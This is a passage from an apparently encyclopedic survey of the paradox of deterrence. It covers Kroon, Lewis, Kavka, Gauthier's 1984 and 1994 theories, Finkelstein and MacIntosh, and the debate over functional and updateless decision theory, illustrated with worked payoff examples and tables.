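Kroon accepts the separate verdicts on the acts but denies that the defender has to be irrational. He argues that a fully rational person can intend to retaliate if attacked while knowing that retaliating would be irrational, and he answers several arguments that this is impossible.

One argument is that rational people are disposed to act rationally, so they can't also be disposed to retaliate pointlessly. But having a disposition doesn't mean showing it in every conceivable situation. A glass is fragile even if some strange change in its chemistry would keep it from breaking. Likewise, a person can be perfectly rational now even if she would act irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease.

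Kroon thinks it can be rational to arrange to act irrationally, even though doing so on purpose may seem worse. Kroon's example is a woman called Smith, who would become psychotic if a certain event occurred, with disastrous consequences for whoever had caused it. People who might want to bring the event about therefore leave her alone. Smith could have treatment to remove this vulnerability but refuses because the vulnerability protects her, and Kroon thinks her refusal only confirms how rational she is.

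But Smith doesn't intend to become psychotic and wouldn't recognize herself in what she did, whereas a defender who intends to retaliate has to plan on doing it. Kroon takes most seriously the argument that a rational person makes such plans by imagining the situation and reasoning from the beliefs and desires she has now. A rational defender would imagine that the attack had happened, see that retaliation would only add to the misery, and decide against it.

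Kroon thinks this leaves out emotion. After all the defender has done to show how much she cares about preventing an attack on her country, she becomes angry and wants revenge when she imagines one. In her imagination she chooses to retaliate, although she knows it would be irrational. The anger comes from commitments she really has, so she doesn't need the new values that Kavka supposed she would. She then makes retaliation easy to carry out by keeping the weapons and avoiding long reviews or delays that would give her time to calm down. Potential attackers can see all this and tell how she might react.

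One objection is that people often feel brave or vengeful when they watch a violent film but would behave quite differently in real life. Kroon agrees that this is a problem when the victim would be an ally, and says it always weakened the American promise to defend Western Europe. He thinks anger is a better guide when the attack would destroy the defender's own society.

Another objection is that the defender will prove to be irrational if the threat fails and she retaliates. Kroon accepts this and calls it bad luck. But then two defenders could have the same attitudes, and only the one nobody attacks would remain fully rational. This is odd, because we normally take rationality to depend on how people think and choose rather than on what their enemies do.

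Kroon says that a truly rational defender would decide against retaliating if the attack came, so the threat works only because the attacker can't rely on her staying rational. In the running example, it works only if the opportunist puts the chance that she gives way to anger above 40%. Kroon acknowledges that if the defender's state of mind doesn't count as a rational intention, her threat shares some features with Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, though it involves more planning.

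Kroon's account doesn't help with the toxin puzzle. Anger can lead someone to imagine choosing revenge, but no comparable emotion leads people to imagine choosing a day of sickness. Kroon says he hasn't defended a person who can intend whatever it would be useful to intend. Someone who could seriously contemplate adding two and two and getting five, because this would deter an enemy, would still be irrational.

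### Is nuclear deterrence an actual case?

Lewis compares the paradox of deterrence to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. If you accepted, you would apparently be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thinks a Christian should reply that the case is bogus, because the Devil cannot grant salvation. He considers the paradox of nuclear deterrence just as bogus, because no commander could know that retaliating would be useless.

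He argues that after a large nuclear attack, an American president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some had been. The president might not know which way the wind was blowing or how many weapons the enemy had left, and he couldn't know whether hunger, disease and disorder would kill more people than the bombs. He would therefore be far from knowing whether he still had a country to protect.

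The president would never face a choice as simple as the one in the running example. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy hadn't yet fired, persuade it to stop, or keep it from dominating whatever remained of the world. It might also provoke another attack, and it would kill vast numbers of people who had no say in what their government did. Surrender might be better. Lewis nevertheless thinks a counterattack could be right, in the sense of being the best gamble on the available evidence.

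Lewis hopes and believes that the people in charge of American weapons intend to use them only if, and only as far as, it would be right. If so, there is nothing wrong with acting on their intention, and there is no paradox. If they intend more than that, he thinks it was wrong to form the intention, because it is dangerous and unnecessary. It is unnecessary because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and that prospect is frightening enough to deter. The situation then fails Kavka's requirement that the defender probably needs a wrongful intention to prevent the attack, so again there is no paradox.

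Kavka and Kenny objected that the paradox returns at the highest level of escalation. A country might plan a limited and useful response to a limited attack, but it would presumably answer an all-out attack on its cities with an all-out attack of its own. Such a response could only be vengeance, and fear of it may be what keeps a war limited. Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that if the Soviets did not answer a limited Western strike by attacking Western cities, it would be because they feared an all-out attack on their own population.

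Lewis agrees that all-out retaliation could never be right, but he doesn't think the United States intends it, because its leaders wouldn't be able to recognize an all-out attack as one. They might launch a useless counterattack, but they would do so hoping it would achieve something. If he is wrong and they do intend useless vengeance, he still thinks deterrence doesn't need that intention, even when the aim is to stop a war from escalating.

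American war plans did include "massive attack options". Lewis warns against inferring intentions from plans, since military planners draw up many options that nobody may ever mean to use. The plans also frighten the enemy whether or not anyone intends to follow them. But neither point shows what the people who would carry out the plans intend. Kenny argues that a country has the power to destroy another's population only if people throughout its chain of command are willing to kill millions of noncombatants when ordered to. He says the armed forces require this willingness of everyone involved.

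Kavka is less confident than Lewis that the threat of a useful counterattack would always be enough. He agrees that the nuclear powers of the time were cautious, but argues that deterrence also has to work against future leaders who are more willing to take risks, and in crises where every alternative to attacking looks bad. A country that planned to adopt a harsher policy once such a leader appeared might do so too late, since, as he notes, the Western democracies were slow to recognize the danger from Hitler. An enemy could also respond to a policy of sparing civilians by moving its most valuable military and economic assets into cities.

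Leaders might instead put off deciding whether they would retaliate. Kavka doubts that this avoids the wrongful intention. If a country has the weapons, has plans to use them and would probably carry out those plans after an attack, he is inclined to say that the country intends to retaliate, even if its leaders are all undecided. He concludes that nobody knows whether the paradox applies to nuclear deterrence.

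## Can a good policy make a costly act of retaliation rational?

Kavka and Lewis would let the defender form the intention to retaliate but tell it not to retaliate. Gauthier thought that a defender who was right to form the intention would also be right to act on it. He defended this view in 1984 and withdrew much of it ten years later. He had changed his baseline, which is the alternative we compare an act with when we ask whether it leaves the agent better off.

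### The 1984 theory

MacIntosh, following Vorobej, says that on Gauthier's first theory (1984) an act inherits its rationality from the intention to perform it. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, reports Gauthier's formula for when a threat is worth making, which is equivalent to the inequality in the worked example. The defender's threat meets that condition, so on this theory the defender should threaten, and should retaliate if the attack comes.

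Gauthier argues that retaliating must be rational because intending to retaliate is rational, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. MacIntosh says this looks like a bad argument at first, because retaliation doesn't become rational just because the defender would benefit if it were. He then considers the defense that, although wishing can't make a statement true, what counts as rational may depend on what serves our aims. He replies that, even so, the intention's usefulness shows only that it must be able to cause retaliation, not that the retaliation would be rational.

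The theory does let an agent drop an intention if she finds herself in circumstances she didn't foresee, or if she decides she never had a good reason to form it. But a threat can fail without either happening. The defender in the example knew from the start that the threat had a 0.1 chance of failing.

### Vorobej's objection

Vorobej showed that Gauthier's own principles could lead to the opposite conclusion. As MacIntosh states the objection, the best disposition is retaliatory before an attack but non-retaliatory afterward. If acts inherit their rationality from the best disposition, retaliating after an attack is irrational. And if nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, the defender can't rationally form the intention to retaliate, even before an attack.

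Gauthier answered that the defender had already allowed for the possibility of failure when she chose her disposition, so counting it again would be a mistake. MacIntosh disagrees, arguing that the figure of 9 was the value of a gamble the defender took when she might still have deterred the attack. She now knows that she has lost the gamble, so retaliating can't deter the attack and will certainly do harm.

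MacIntosh also considers whether the disposition could be something the defender can't revoke, like a doomsday machine inside her head. That would avoid Vorobej's objection, because she couldn't reconsider. But she also wouldn't be choosing to retaliate when the time came, and Gauthier wanted retaliation to be a free and rational choice made after the attack. MacIntosh compares her to someone who puts a slow poison in another person's soup and regrets it when it is too late for an antidote. The poisoner killed the victim voluntarily, but is no longer choosing to kill him by the time the regret comes.

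### The harvest and the lane

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts again with assurances. An assurance is a sincere undertaking to do something costly in return for a benefit that one will already have received when the time comes to act.

His example comes from Hume. Your crops will be ready to harvest next week and your neighbor's a week later. You would both do better harvesting together than alone. But once your neighbor has helped you, helping in return would only be extra work for you. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so your reputation doesn't matter, and you don't care about your neighbor. If you judge each act on its own, you won't help. Your neighbor can foresee this and won't help you either, so you both harvest alone.

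You could avoid this by giving a sincere assurance, but you can't sincerely promise to do something you expect to have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that someone who judges each act on its own will sometimes fail to achieve the aim this method is supposed to serve.

Gauthier considers the reply that you should make yourself irrational, as Parfit's man did with the robber. He thinks this reply treats rational action too much like true belief. The objector thinks helping your neighbor is irrational even if you benefit from being someone who would help, just as a false belief is still false even if it is useful to hold. Gauthier denies that single acts have to meet an independent standard of this kind. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best, counting the effects of both the acts it tells you to do and the acts it makes possible, such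 as giving an assurance.

This doesn't mean keeping every commitment. Suppose you promise to meet someone no matter what, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the other person, Gauthier thinks you should break the promise. But suppose you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, and the owner would have accepted $50. Gauthier thinks you should still pay the $100. If people knew that you would refuse to pay whenever you decided you had offered too much, they would be foolish to deal with you.

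Gauthier bases his test on the difference between these cases. He compares how well you can do while keeping the commitment with how well you would have done if you had made no commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, you should keep it, even if you could have made a better commitment. If keeping it is worse, the commitment was foolish and you should do whatever is best from now on.

Returning your neighbor's help passes this test, because harvesting together is better for you than harvesting alone. Drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle also passes, because you would rather be sick for a day and have the million dollars than have neither.

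In Gauthier's example of a threat, your farm lies between your neighbor's farm and the public road, and the two of you have shared the upkeep of the stretch of lane you both use. Your neighbor now plans to stop contributing, expecting you to maintain it alone because you need it. You threaten to let the lane fall into disrepair if he stops. If he stops anyway and you carry out the threat, you will have no usable lane. You would prefer never to have made the threat and to be maintaining the lane alone. Carrying out the threat therefore fails the test. You can see this in advance, so you can't sincerely make the threat.

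You have to carry out a threat when it has failed. This matters to Gauthier because, however reasonable it was to make the threat, you now know that making it left you worse off. You have to keep an assurance when it has worked, so you learn nothing like that when your neighbor helps you with the harvest. On the 1984 theory, you would carry out the failed threat anyway, which is why Gauthier gave that theory up. He admitted that the result was "personally somewhat embarrassing", since he had defended the rationality of deterrence more than once.

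The defender in the running example also fails the new test. Retaliating is worth 0, but the defender would have had 2 if it had never made the threat, because only the determined attacker attacks despite the threat, and it would have attacked anyway.

### Useful assurances that fail the test

The test also rules out some assurances that would benefit both people. In an example of Gauthier's, if your neighbor doesn't help you harvest, you get 5 and your neighbor gets 9. If your neighbor helps you and you help in return, your neighbor gets 10, and you have a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting nothing. You find out which before you have to return the help.

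Giving the assurance and keeping it is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to you on average, which is better than 5. But if you are unlucky, keeping the assurance leaves you with 0, when you would have had 5 without it. Under the test, you should break it in that case. So you can sincerely offer to return the help only if you are lucky.

Your neighbor would refuse that offer. Your neighbor gets 0 if you don't return the help, so the offer is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, while refusing is worth 9. Because you can't bind yourself to accept bad luck, you lose an expected 1.4 and your neighbor loses 1.

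MacIntosh argues that an assurance like this has the same structure as a threat. Both improve your prospects at the risk of having to do something that leaves you worse off than if you had made no commitment. He isn't sure that refusing such risks is rational. A defender that follows the 1994 theory avoids the small chance of having to retaliate but faces a greater chance of attack, and in the running example it gets 6 instead of 9. To MacIntosh, the 1994 theory seems to recommend forming intentions that minimize the worst possible loss, whereas the 1984 theory recommends forming those that maximize expected value.

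MacIntosh also asks why someone who can keep an assurance couldn't carry out a threat. In both cases, she knows that going back on her word would now make her better off. Someone who keeps an assurance at least has the consolation of still being better off than if she had never given it. He doubts that this consolation should decide the matter, given how much a defender gives up by not threatening.

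### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier's own solution is to use a wider baseline for comparison. An agent can adopt a policy of making threats and carrying them out. When a threat fails, she compares carrying it out with never having had the policy. His example is a firm with a policy of retaliating against competitors that cut their prices.

Suppose ten rivals decide at the same moment whether to cut their prices, and the firm will never deal with any of them again, so its reputation doesn't matter. Each price cut costs the firm 5 if the firm tolerates it and 8 if the firm punishes it. All ten rivals cut their prices if the firm has no policy of punishing price cuts, but only two do if it has one.

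| Baseline | Firm's loss if it punishes | Firm's loss under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| This act: tolerate the price cut now | 8 | 5 |
| This threat: never have threatened this rival | 8 | 5 |
| The policy: never have had the policy | 16 | 50 |

Punishing is a mistake under both of the first two comparisons, which give the same figures for different reasons. If the firm tolerates the price cut now, it loses 5. If it had never threatened this rival, the rival would still have cut its price, and the firm would also have lost 5.

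The third comparison includes the eight rivals that the policy deterred. Punishing the other two costs the firm 16 in total, but without the policy it would have lost 50. On Gauthier's account, the firm therefore acts rationally when it punishes both, even though each punishment taken alone makes it worse off.

This works only if the policy deters enough rivals. If six of them cut their prices, the firm loses 48 by punishing them all, which is less than 50. If seven do, it would lose 56, so punishing them fails the test. A rival that knows the firm reasons this way and expects at least six others to cut their prices therefore expects no punishment. So all ten might cut their prices because each expects the others to, even though it would have been rational to enforce the policy if only two had.

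The policy baseline doesn't justify punishing a rival when the firm can make the threat only once. If the only rival cuts its price anyway, the firm loses 8 by punishing and would have lost 5 without the policy. However likely the threat was to succeed, no other rivals' restraint can make up for the loss. The defender in the running example has the same problem. It faces one possible attacker once, so comparing retaliation with having had no policy is the same as comparing it with having made no threat.

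The defender might try to avoid this problem by treating the single threat as part of a wider policy that has been beneficial elsewhere. Under Gauthier's test, the agent need only be better off than with no policy at all, so gains from some threats can outweigh losses from others. Much then depends on which threats belong to the same policy. If the defender could have left this threat out and kept all the other gains, it is hard to see why those gains should count in favor of carrying it out. Gauthier would reply that if the policy includes the threat, the defender must carry it out, just as someone who offers $100 must pay $100 even if $50 would have been enough.

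### Apocalyptic threats

Even a wide policy can't justify every threat. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring complete disaster on the person who made it.

Suppose one of the firm's ten rivals is so large that punishing it would cost the firm 60. Without a threat, this rival would certainly cut its price, which would cost the firm 5. With a threat, the chance of a price cut is only 1%, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. Under the 1984 theory, the firm should make the threat. But if the rival cuts its price anyway, punishing it would cost more than the 50 the firm would have lost with no policy against any of its rivals. The firm would then have no reason to punish it, even on the policy baseline, so the firm can't sincerely threaten to.

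Gauthier concludes that "a rational agent cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat", even if she reasonably expects that making the threat would be best for her. A threat of all-out nuclear retaliation seems to be apocalyptic in this sense, so his appeal to policies doesn't show that it can be rational to make the kind of threat that made the debate urgent.

He accepts that his theory will sometimes stop a rational agent from doing what would have served her best. But he thinks the 1984 theory has a comparable fault, because it requires an agent to continue with a plan even when she can see it leading to disaster. In his view, no theory can ensure that an agent's choices look best from every point in her life. He also suggests that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, since the rational response to threats may be a policy of resisting them.

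According to Finkelstein, Gauthier later gave up even the appeal to policies, because of an objection by the philosopher Joe Mintoff. If the first threat made under a new policy fails, the policy hasn't brought any benefits yet, so the agent can justify carrying out the threat only by future benefits that may never arrive. She knows from the beginning that this could happen, so she can't rationally adopt the policy.

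The firm with ten rivals avoids part of this objection, because it has already deterred eight of them by the time it has to punish anyone. But it has to adopt the policy before it knows how many rivals it will deter, so it could still end up committed to punishments that leave it worse off than if it had never had the policy.

### Finkelstein: a threat as a gamble

Finkelstein tries to justify a single threat without appealing to a policy. She assumes that the threatener can't bluff, that it has no machine to retaliate on its behalf, and that Gauthier is right about ordinary assurances.

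In Finkelstein's version of the farming example, Clarence's field is twice as large as Doreen's. Doreen thinks it would be unfair to exchange a full week's help for his, so she offers him a 50% chance of her help if he promises to help her whatever happens. Clarence accepts and loses the coin toss. Finkelstein argues that he should still help Doreen because he got what he bargained for, a 50% chance of her help.

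Finkelstein's argument depends on the idea that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. Some courts have treated it as one, compensating patients whose doctors negligently deprived them of a chance of recovery, even when that chance was well below 50%. But she acknowledges that most courts and commentators have rejected compensation for merely being exposed to a risk of harm.

If Finkelstein is right, a defender whose threat has failed still benefited from making it, because it gave them a better chance of avoiding the attack. She weighs the value of that better chance against everything the defender would lose by carrying out the threat. She doesn't discount this loss by the probability that the threat will work, because the threat has already failed by the time the defender has to decide.

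In Finkelstein's example, Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job that she wants, so she threatens to tell his wife that he is having an affair. The affair is with Abigail, so carrying out the threat would cost her the equivalent of $300. Stopping him from applying is worth $1,000 to her, and the threat lowers the chance that he applies from 0.8 to 0.6. That reduction is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, the expected cost is 0.6 × $300 = $180, so Abigail should make the threat. On Finkelstein's test, the cost is the full $300, so she shouldn't.

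The threat in the running example passes Finkelstein's test, because the improved chance is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and the defender loses only 2 by retaliating. But her test sets a much stricter limit on how destructive a threat can be than the 1984 theory does. With the other figures unchanged, the value of retaliation to the defender can fall to −30 under the 1984 theory, but only to −1.2 under Finkelstein's test. She thinks this helps explain why many people find threats of nuclear retaliation irrational.

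Finkelstein is mainly interested in whether carrying out a threat can be morally right. Suppose a police officer warns a fleeing suspect to stop or be shot. She thinks killing someone who is presumed innocent just to stop him from getting away would be excessive, but that shooting him after a warning may sometimes be acceptable. She objects to justifying the shooting by its effect on other suspects, because that would use one person as an example to others without justifying what was done to him. Gauthier's policy baseline is open to the same moral objection, since the benefits that justify punishing two of the rivals come from the restraint of the other eight.

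Under Finkelstein's test, the case for shooting rests on the chance that the warning would have stopped this suspect. The more dangerous the suspect and the more effective the warning, the easier the shooting is to justify. The test wouldn't allow a town to machine-gun people who walked on the courthouse lawn, however clearly it had warned them, because trespassing does so little harm. But she admits that moral advantages and disadvantages can't be measured precisely, and she is unsure whether a practice's benefits to society could be enough to justify violence.

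The argument's weak point is its assumption that a chance still counts after it has come to nothing. A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, but it is hard to see why someone who knows she has lost should still give weight to the chance she had. Finkelstein thinks that if Gauthier is right about ordinary assurances, he must extend his argument to risky ones. She recognizes that someone could also argue in the other direction, that if it is irrational to keep a risky assurance after losing the gamble, perhaps it was never rational to keep an ordinary one.

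### Why honor a policy that has already worked?

The three baselines leave out another option. Once its policy has deterred eight rivals, the firm could tolerate the other two price cuts and lose 10 in total, instead of the 16 it would lose by punishing them. Punishing may be better than never having had the policy, but abandoning the policy at that point is better still.

MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and thinks it defeats both of Gauthier's theories. An agent chooses an intention because it will make others act in ways that serve her aims. Once they have acted, a different intention would serve those same aims better, so she should drop the old one. In the harvest case, once your neighbor has helped you, you would do better to form a new intention not to help in return. If others can predict this, the firm's policy deters nobody and the firm loses 50, and you harvest your crops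 alone.

Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that someone who would revert in this way doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees that this is a disadvantage. But he doesn't think an agent can escape it just by choosing differently while keeping the same aims, since those aims will always give her a reason to revert.

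Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends "resolute choice". A resolute agent adopts the best overall plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. Another kind of agent predicts what she will want to do later and adopts only plans that she will then want to follow. If she ran the firm, she would foresee that she would rather tolerate the two price cuts, so she couldn't adopt the policy. The firm would then lose 50, compared with 16 under a resolute agent.

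This argument appeals to results, a standard Finkelstein describes as pragmatic because it judges a way of reasoning only by how well off it leaves the reasoner. A critic can accept that resolute firms do better and still ask why the firm should punish the last two rivals when punishing them achieves nothing further. A defender of resolute choice would answer that a firm that would ask this then could never have deterred the other eight. That is a reason to be resolute beforehand, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to punish afterward.

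### Changing one's aims

MacIntosh's own solution is for the defender to change what she wants. She starts out wanting as little harm as possible. She can best serve that aim by coming to prefer retaliation if someone attacks her despite a threat she expected to deter them, while otherwise still wanting as little harm as possible. If the attack comes, retaliating serves the aims she has at that moment, and a potential attacker who understands this will expect her to do it.

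This also deals with the reversion problem. After the attack, her new aims give her no reason to go back to her old ones, because going back would stop her from retaliating.

Lewis had objected that a desire for revenge might conflict with everything else the defender cared about. MacIntosh replies that the defender has to revise all her preferences together, so that retaliating comes first if she is attacked and minimizing harm comes first in every other case. He admits that satisfying a preference by giving it up may seem odd. His example is someone who will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to badly want not to have it. MacIntosh thinks you should change your preference if you want to own the thing, rather than to enjoy owning it. You can get what you originally wanted without still wanting it, just as you can want your family to inherit your money although you won't be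 there to see it.

The defender might need hypnosis or a drug to change her aims like this, but MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person wouldn't. Her desires would change on their own when that best served the desires she already had, just as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. This comparison is questionable because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, whereas the advantage of wanting to retaliate doesn't show that there is anything good about retaliating, just as the comfort a belief brings doesn't show that it is true.

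MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's 1994 theory is inconsistent without a change of aims. Suppose the defender could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. Under the theory, she should arrange this because it would make her life go better. But he thinks the theory also implies that she should not, because the brainwashing would give her an intention that is irrational under the theory. The inconsistency follows only if it is irrational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention, and Kavka and Parfit deny that it is.

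Another difficulty concerns when the defender should retaliate. MacIntosh says that her new desire gives her no reason to retaliate against someone whom no threat could have made less likely to attack. In the running example, that describes the determined attacker, the only one that attacks even when it believes the threat. If the defender works this out, she won't retaliate, and an opportunist might then attack in the hope of passing for a determined attacker. To prevent this, she would have to want to retaliate even against attackers she could never have deterred.

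If she can come to want retaliation, and the attacker can see that she does, her threat is credible even in a single encounter. But the policy then gives her a reason to change her values, and by her new values retaliating is no longer costly, so the policy hasn't made a costly act rational.

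## What follows if agents choose policies rather than acts?

MacIntosh's defender has to change what she wants before she can make a credible threat. Some decision theorists think she could instead keep her aims and change how she decides. On their view, she should work out which policy is best and follow it after an attack, even though she can see that doing so will leave her worse off from then on.

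The best-known version is *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the works with similar ideas, but on failed threats their theory is closer to the 1984 view that Gauthier gave up. It recommends the policy that does best on average, counting the attacks that never happen, even if a defender whose threat has failed is worse off than if she had never made it.

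### An attacker that predicts the defender

So far, the running example has used assumed probabilities of an attack with and without a threat. Suppose instead that the attacker predicts whether the defender would retaliate, and attacks only if it predicts no retaliation. Its prediction is right with probability q, whichever policy the defender has. The two sides meet only once.

If the defender's policy is to retaliate, a correct prediction means no attack, which is worth 10. A mistaken prediction means an attack and then retaliation, which is worth 0. The policy's expected value is therefore 10q.

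If the defender's policy is not to retaliate, a correct prediction leads to an unanswered attack, worth 2, and a mistaken one leads to no attack, worth 10. This policy is worth 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q. Retaliating is the better policy when 10q is greater than 10 − 8q, or when q is above 5/9 (about 56%).

| Accuracy of the prediction | Policy of retaliating | Policy of not retaliating |
|---|---|---|
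| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

This is the inequality from the worked example, with p0 = q and p1 = 1 − q. In terms of the three outcomes, the accuracy must exceed (a − c)/((a − b) + (a − c)). The threshold is low here because retaliating leaves the defender only 2 worse off than doing nothing. If an answered attack were worth −30, the accuracy would have to exceed 83%, and at −990, it would have to exceed about 99.2%. A policy of catastrophic retaliation therefore makes sense only against an attacker that almost never misreads the defender.

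The attacker may also be better at recognizing one kind of defender than the other. If it always recognizes defenders who won't retaliate, retaliating is the better policy as long as the attacker mistakenly attacks fewer than 80% of the defenders who will.

### Where the four theories differ

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be if you learned you had done it. The two can disagree when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction someone has already made.

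Suppose the attacker's accuracy is 0.9. Whether a causal or an evidential defender will arrange to retaliate depends on when it has to decide.

An agent that follows causal decision theory and one that follows evidential decision theory will both bind themselves to retaliate if they can do so before the attacker predicts their response. Binding themselves causes the attacker to predict retaliation, which gives the first agent a reason to do it, and is evidence that the attacker will predict retaliation, which gives the second agent a reason.

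Now suppose the attacker has made its prediction, but the defender doesn't know what it was and has to program its response immediately. A causal defender reasons that an attack is either coming or not, and that nothing it does now can affect this. It doesn't program retaliation, because doing so can only make things worse. An evidential defender reasons that if it programs retaliation, the attacker has probably predicted this and decided not to attack. It expects 9 from programming retaliation and 2.8 from not doing so, so it programs retaliation.

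Once the attack is visible, the causal and evidential defenders agree. The causal defender can't undo the attack. The evidential defender already knows about it, so retaliating can't be evidence that there won't be one. Both compare 0 with 2 and do nothing.

| Theory | Before the prediction | After the prediction, before any news of an attack | After seeing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Commit to retaliate | Don't retaliate | Don't retaliate |
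| Evidential | Commit to retaliate | Retaliate | Don't retaliate |
| Updateless | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| Functional | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate |

An evidential defender would therefore give up as much as 9 − 2.8 = 6.2 to settle its response before learning whether an attack was coming. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice could make people want to avoid information in this way.

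In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the defender chooses a complete policy, meaning a rule that gives a response to everything it might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it had before observing anything. When the attack comes, the defender does what the policy requires, without choosing again based on what it has just learned. In game-theoretic terms, the theory drops the requirement of subgame perfection.

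Functional decision theory gives the same verdict in a different way. Two calculators that add the same numbers show the same answer, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision and a good prediction of it are related in the same way, because the predictor has worked through the same reasoning. They call this relation subjunctive dependence.

When a defender that follows functional decision theory considers whether to retaliate, it imagines that the attacker's model of it makes the same choice. An attack is then likely if the defender wouldn't retaliate and unlikely if it would. The defender compares its options this way even when it can see that an attack has happened. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent also chooses whole policies, though they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.

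As the first column of the table shows, causal and evidential defenders would both bind themselves to retaliate if they could. In one argument, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Kavka and Lewis disagree because they think it can be right to arrange to do something even if doing it would be wrong.

### Acts the defender knows to be worse

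Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands a single payment of $1, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmailer has already made the demand, so you can no longer avoid blackmail. The defender in the running example is in the same position after the attack.

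Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He also questions the claim that functional agents do better, because that depends on which agents we compare. Among defenders who are already under attack, causal defenders get 2 and functional defenders get 0. But if we include defenders the attacker left alone, causal defenders average 2.8 and functional defenders average 9 at an accuracy of 0.9.

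Schwarz thinks the second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. The engineer would still need to know what the agent's world was like, because functional decision theory would be a bad design in a world where people punished its followers. The engineer could also build a vengeful agent that follows causal decision theory. If the agent would rather suffer than submit, it will refuse under causal decision theory, and blackmailers will leave it alone. This resembles MacIntosh's solution, except that someone else gives the agent its desire for revenge.

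In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) turns the objection into a general principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know for certain what each of your options will bring, you should choose the one that is best for you. Retaliating violates this principle, because the defender knows that the attack has happened and that it will get 0 if it retaliates and 2 if it doesn't.

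His main example is Bomb. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take the left one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

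The researcher Abram Demski defended this verdict in a reply to MacAskill, arguing that a decision problem should specify how people come to face it. In Bomb, we can work this out from the predictor's error rate. People whose policy is to take the left box burn to death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise pay nothing, while those whose policy is to take the right box almost always pay $100. Taking the left box is the better gamble if you choose your policy before you know what is in the boxes.

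MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are a strange guide once you have better information. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tried both and prefer hummus. You should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that you should, because a policy can take account of what you learn, and the best policy in advance was to eat whichever you turned out to prefer. The theories differ only when how you would respond to some information affects how likely you are to receive it. This applies to a defender whose response an attacker can predict, because how the defender would respond affects whether the attack happens.

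This answers the objection that updateless agents ignore evidence, but it doesn't explain why a defender under attack should still care about the cases in which no attack came. MacAskill thinks that doing well in situations you aren't in is a poor reason to choose a worse option in the situation you are in.

Another reply is that the defender may not know whether it is real or simulated. If the attacker predicts the defender's response by running a detailed simulation, the simulated defender also sees an attack and has to choose whether to retaliate. A defender who sees an attack can't rule out being the simulation, in which case retaliating would protect the real defender by deterring the attack. This could give even a causal defender a reason to retaliate, as long as it cares what happens to the real one. But few attackers could simulate a defender in anything like this detail.

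The content of the simulation matters too. One reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that if the predictor simulated you seeing no bomb in the left box, you can infer from seeing one that the predictor has made a mistake. Under updateless decision theory, you can then take the right box and live. Similarly, a policy of retaliating deters only attackers who predict what the defender would do after an attack.

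MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, each by what it causes. On this view, it may be best to be the kind of person who retaliates, even though retaliating is the wrong act. Kavka and Lewis took a similar position on deterrent intentions. The view has much of the appeal of functional decision theory, but a defender that still judges acts for itself would need to acquire a disposition strong enough to override that judgment.

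The dispute over functional decision theory has continued. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by emphasizing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. In 2026 the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argued at length against it in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A post from the following month, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), describes the debate as at an impasse. It suggests that such theories, many of them developed on the online forum LessWrong, have a different purpose from academic decision theory. If they are about which commitments to have, a defender could accept their advice before an attack and still wonder what to do after one.

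### What kind of prediction is enough?

An attacker can correctly predict what a defender will do without working through the defender's reasoning. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only whether each person is Scottish or English and that the two groups tend to choose differently.

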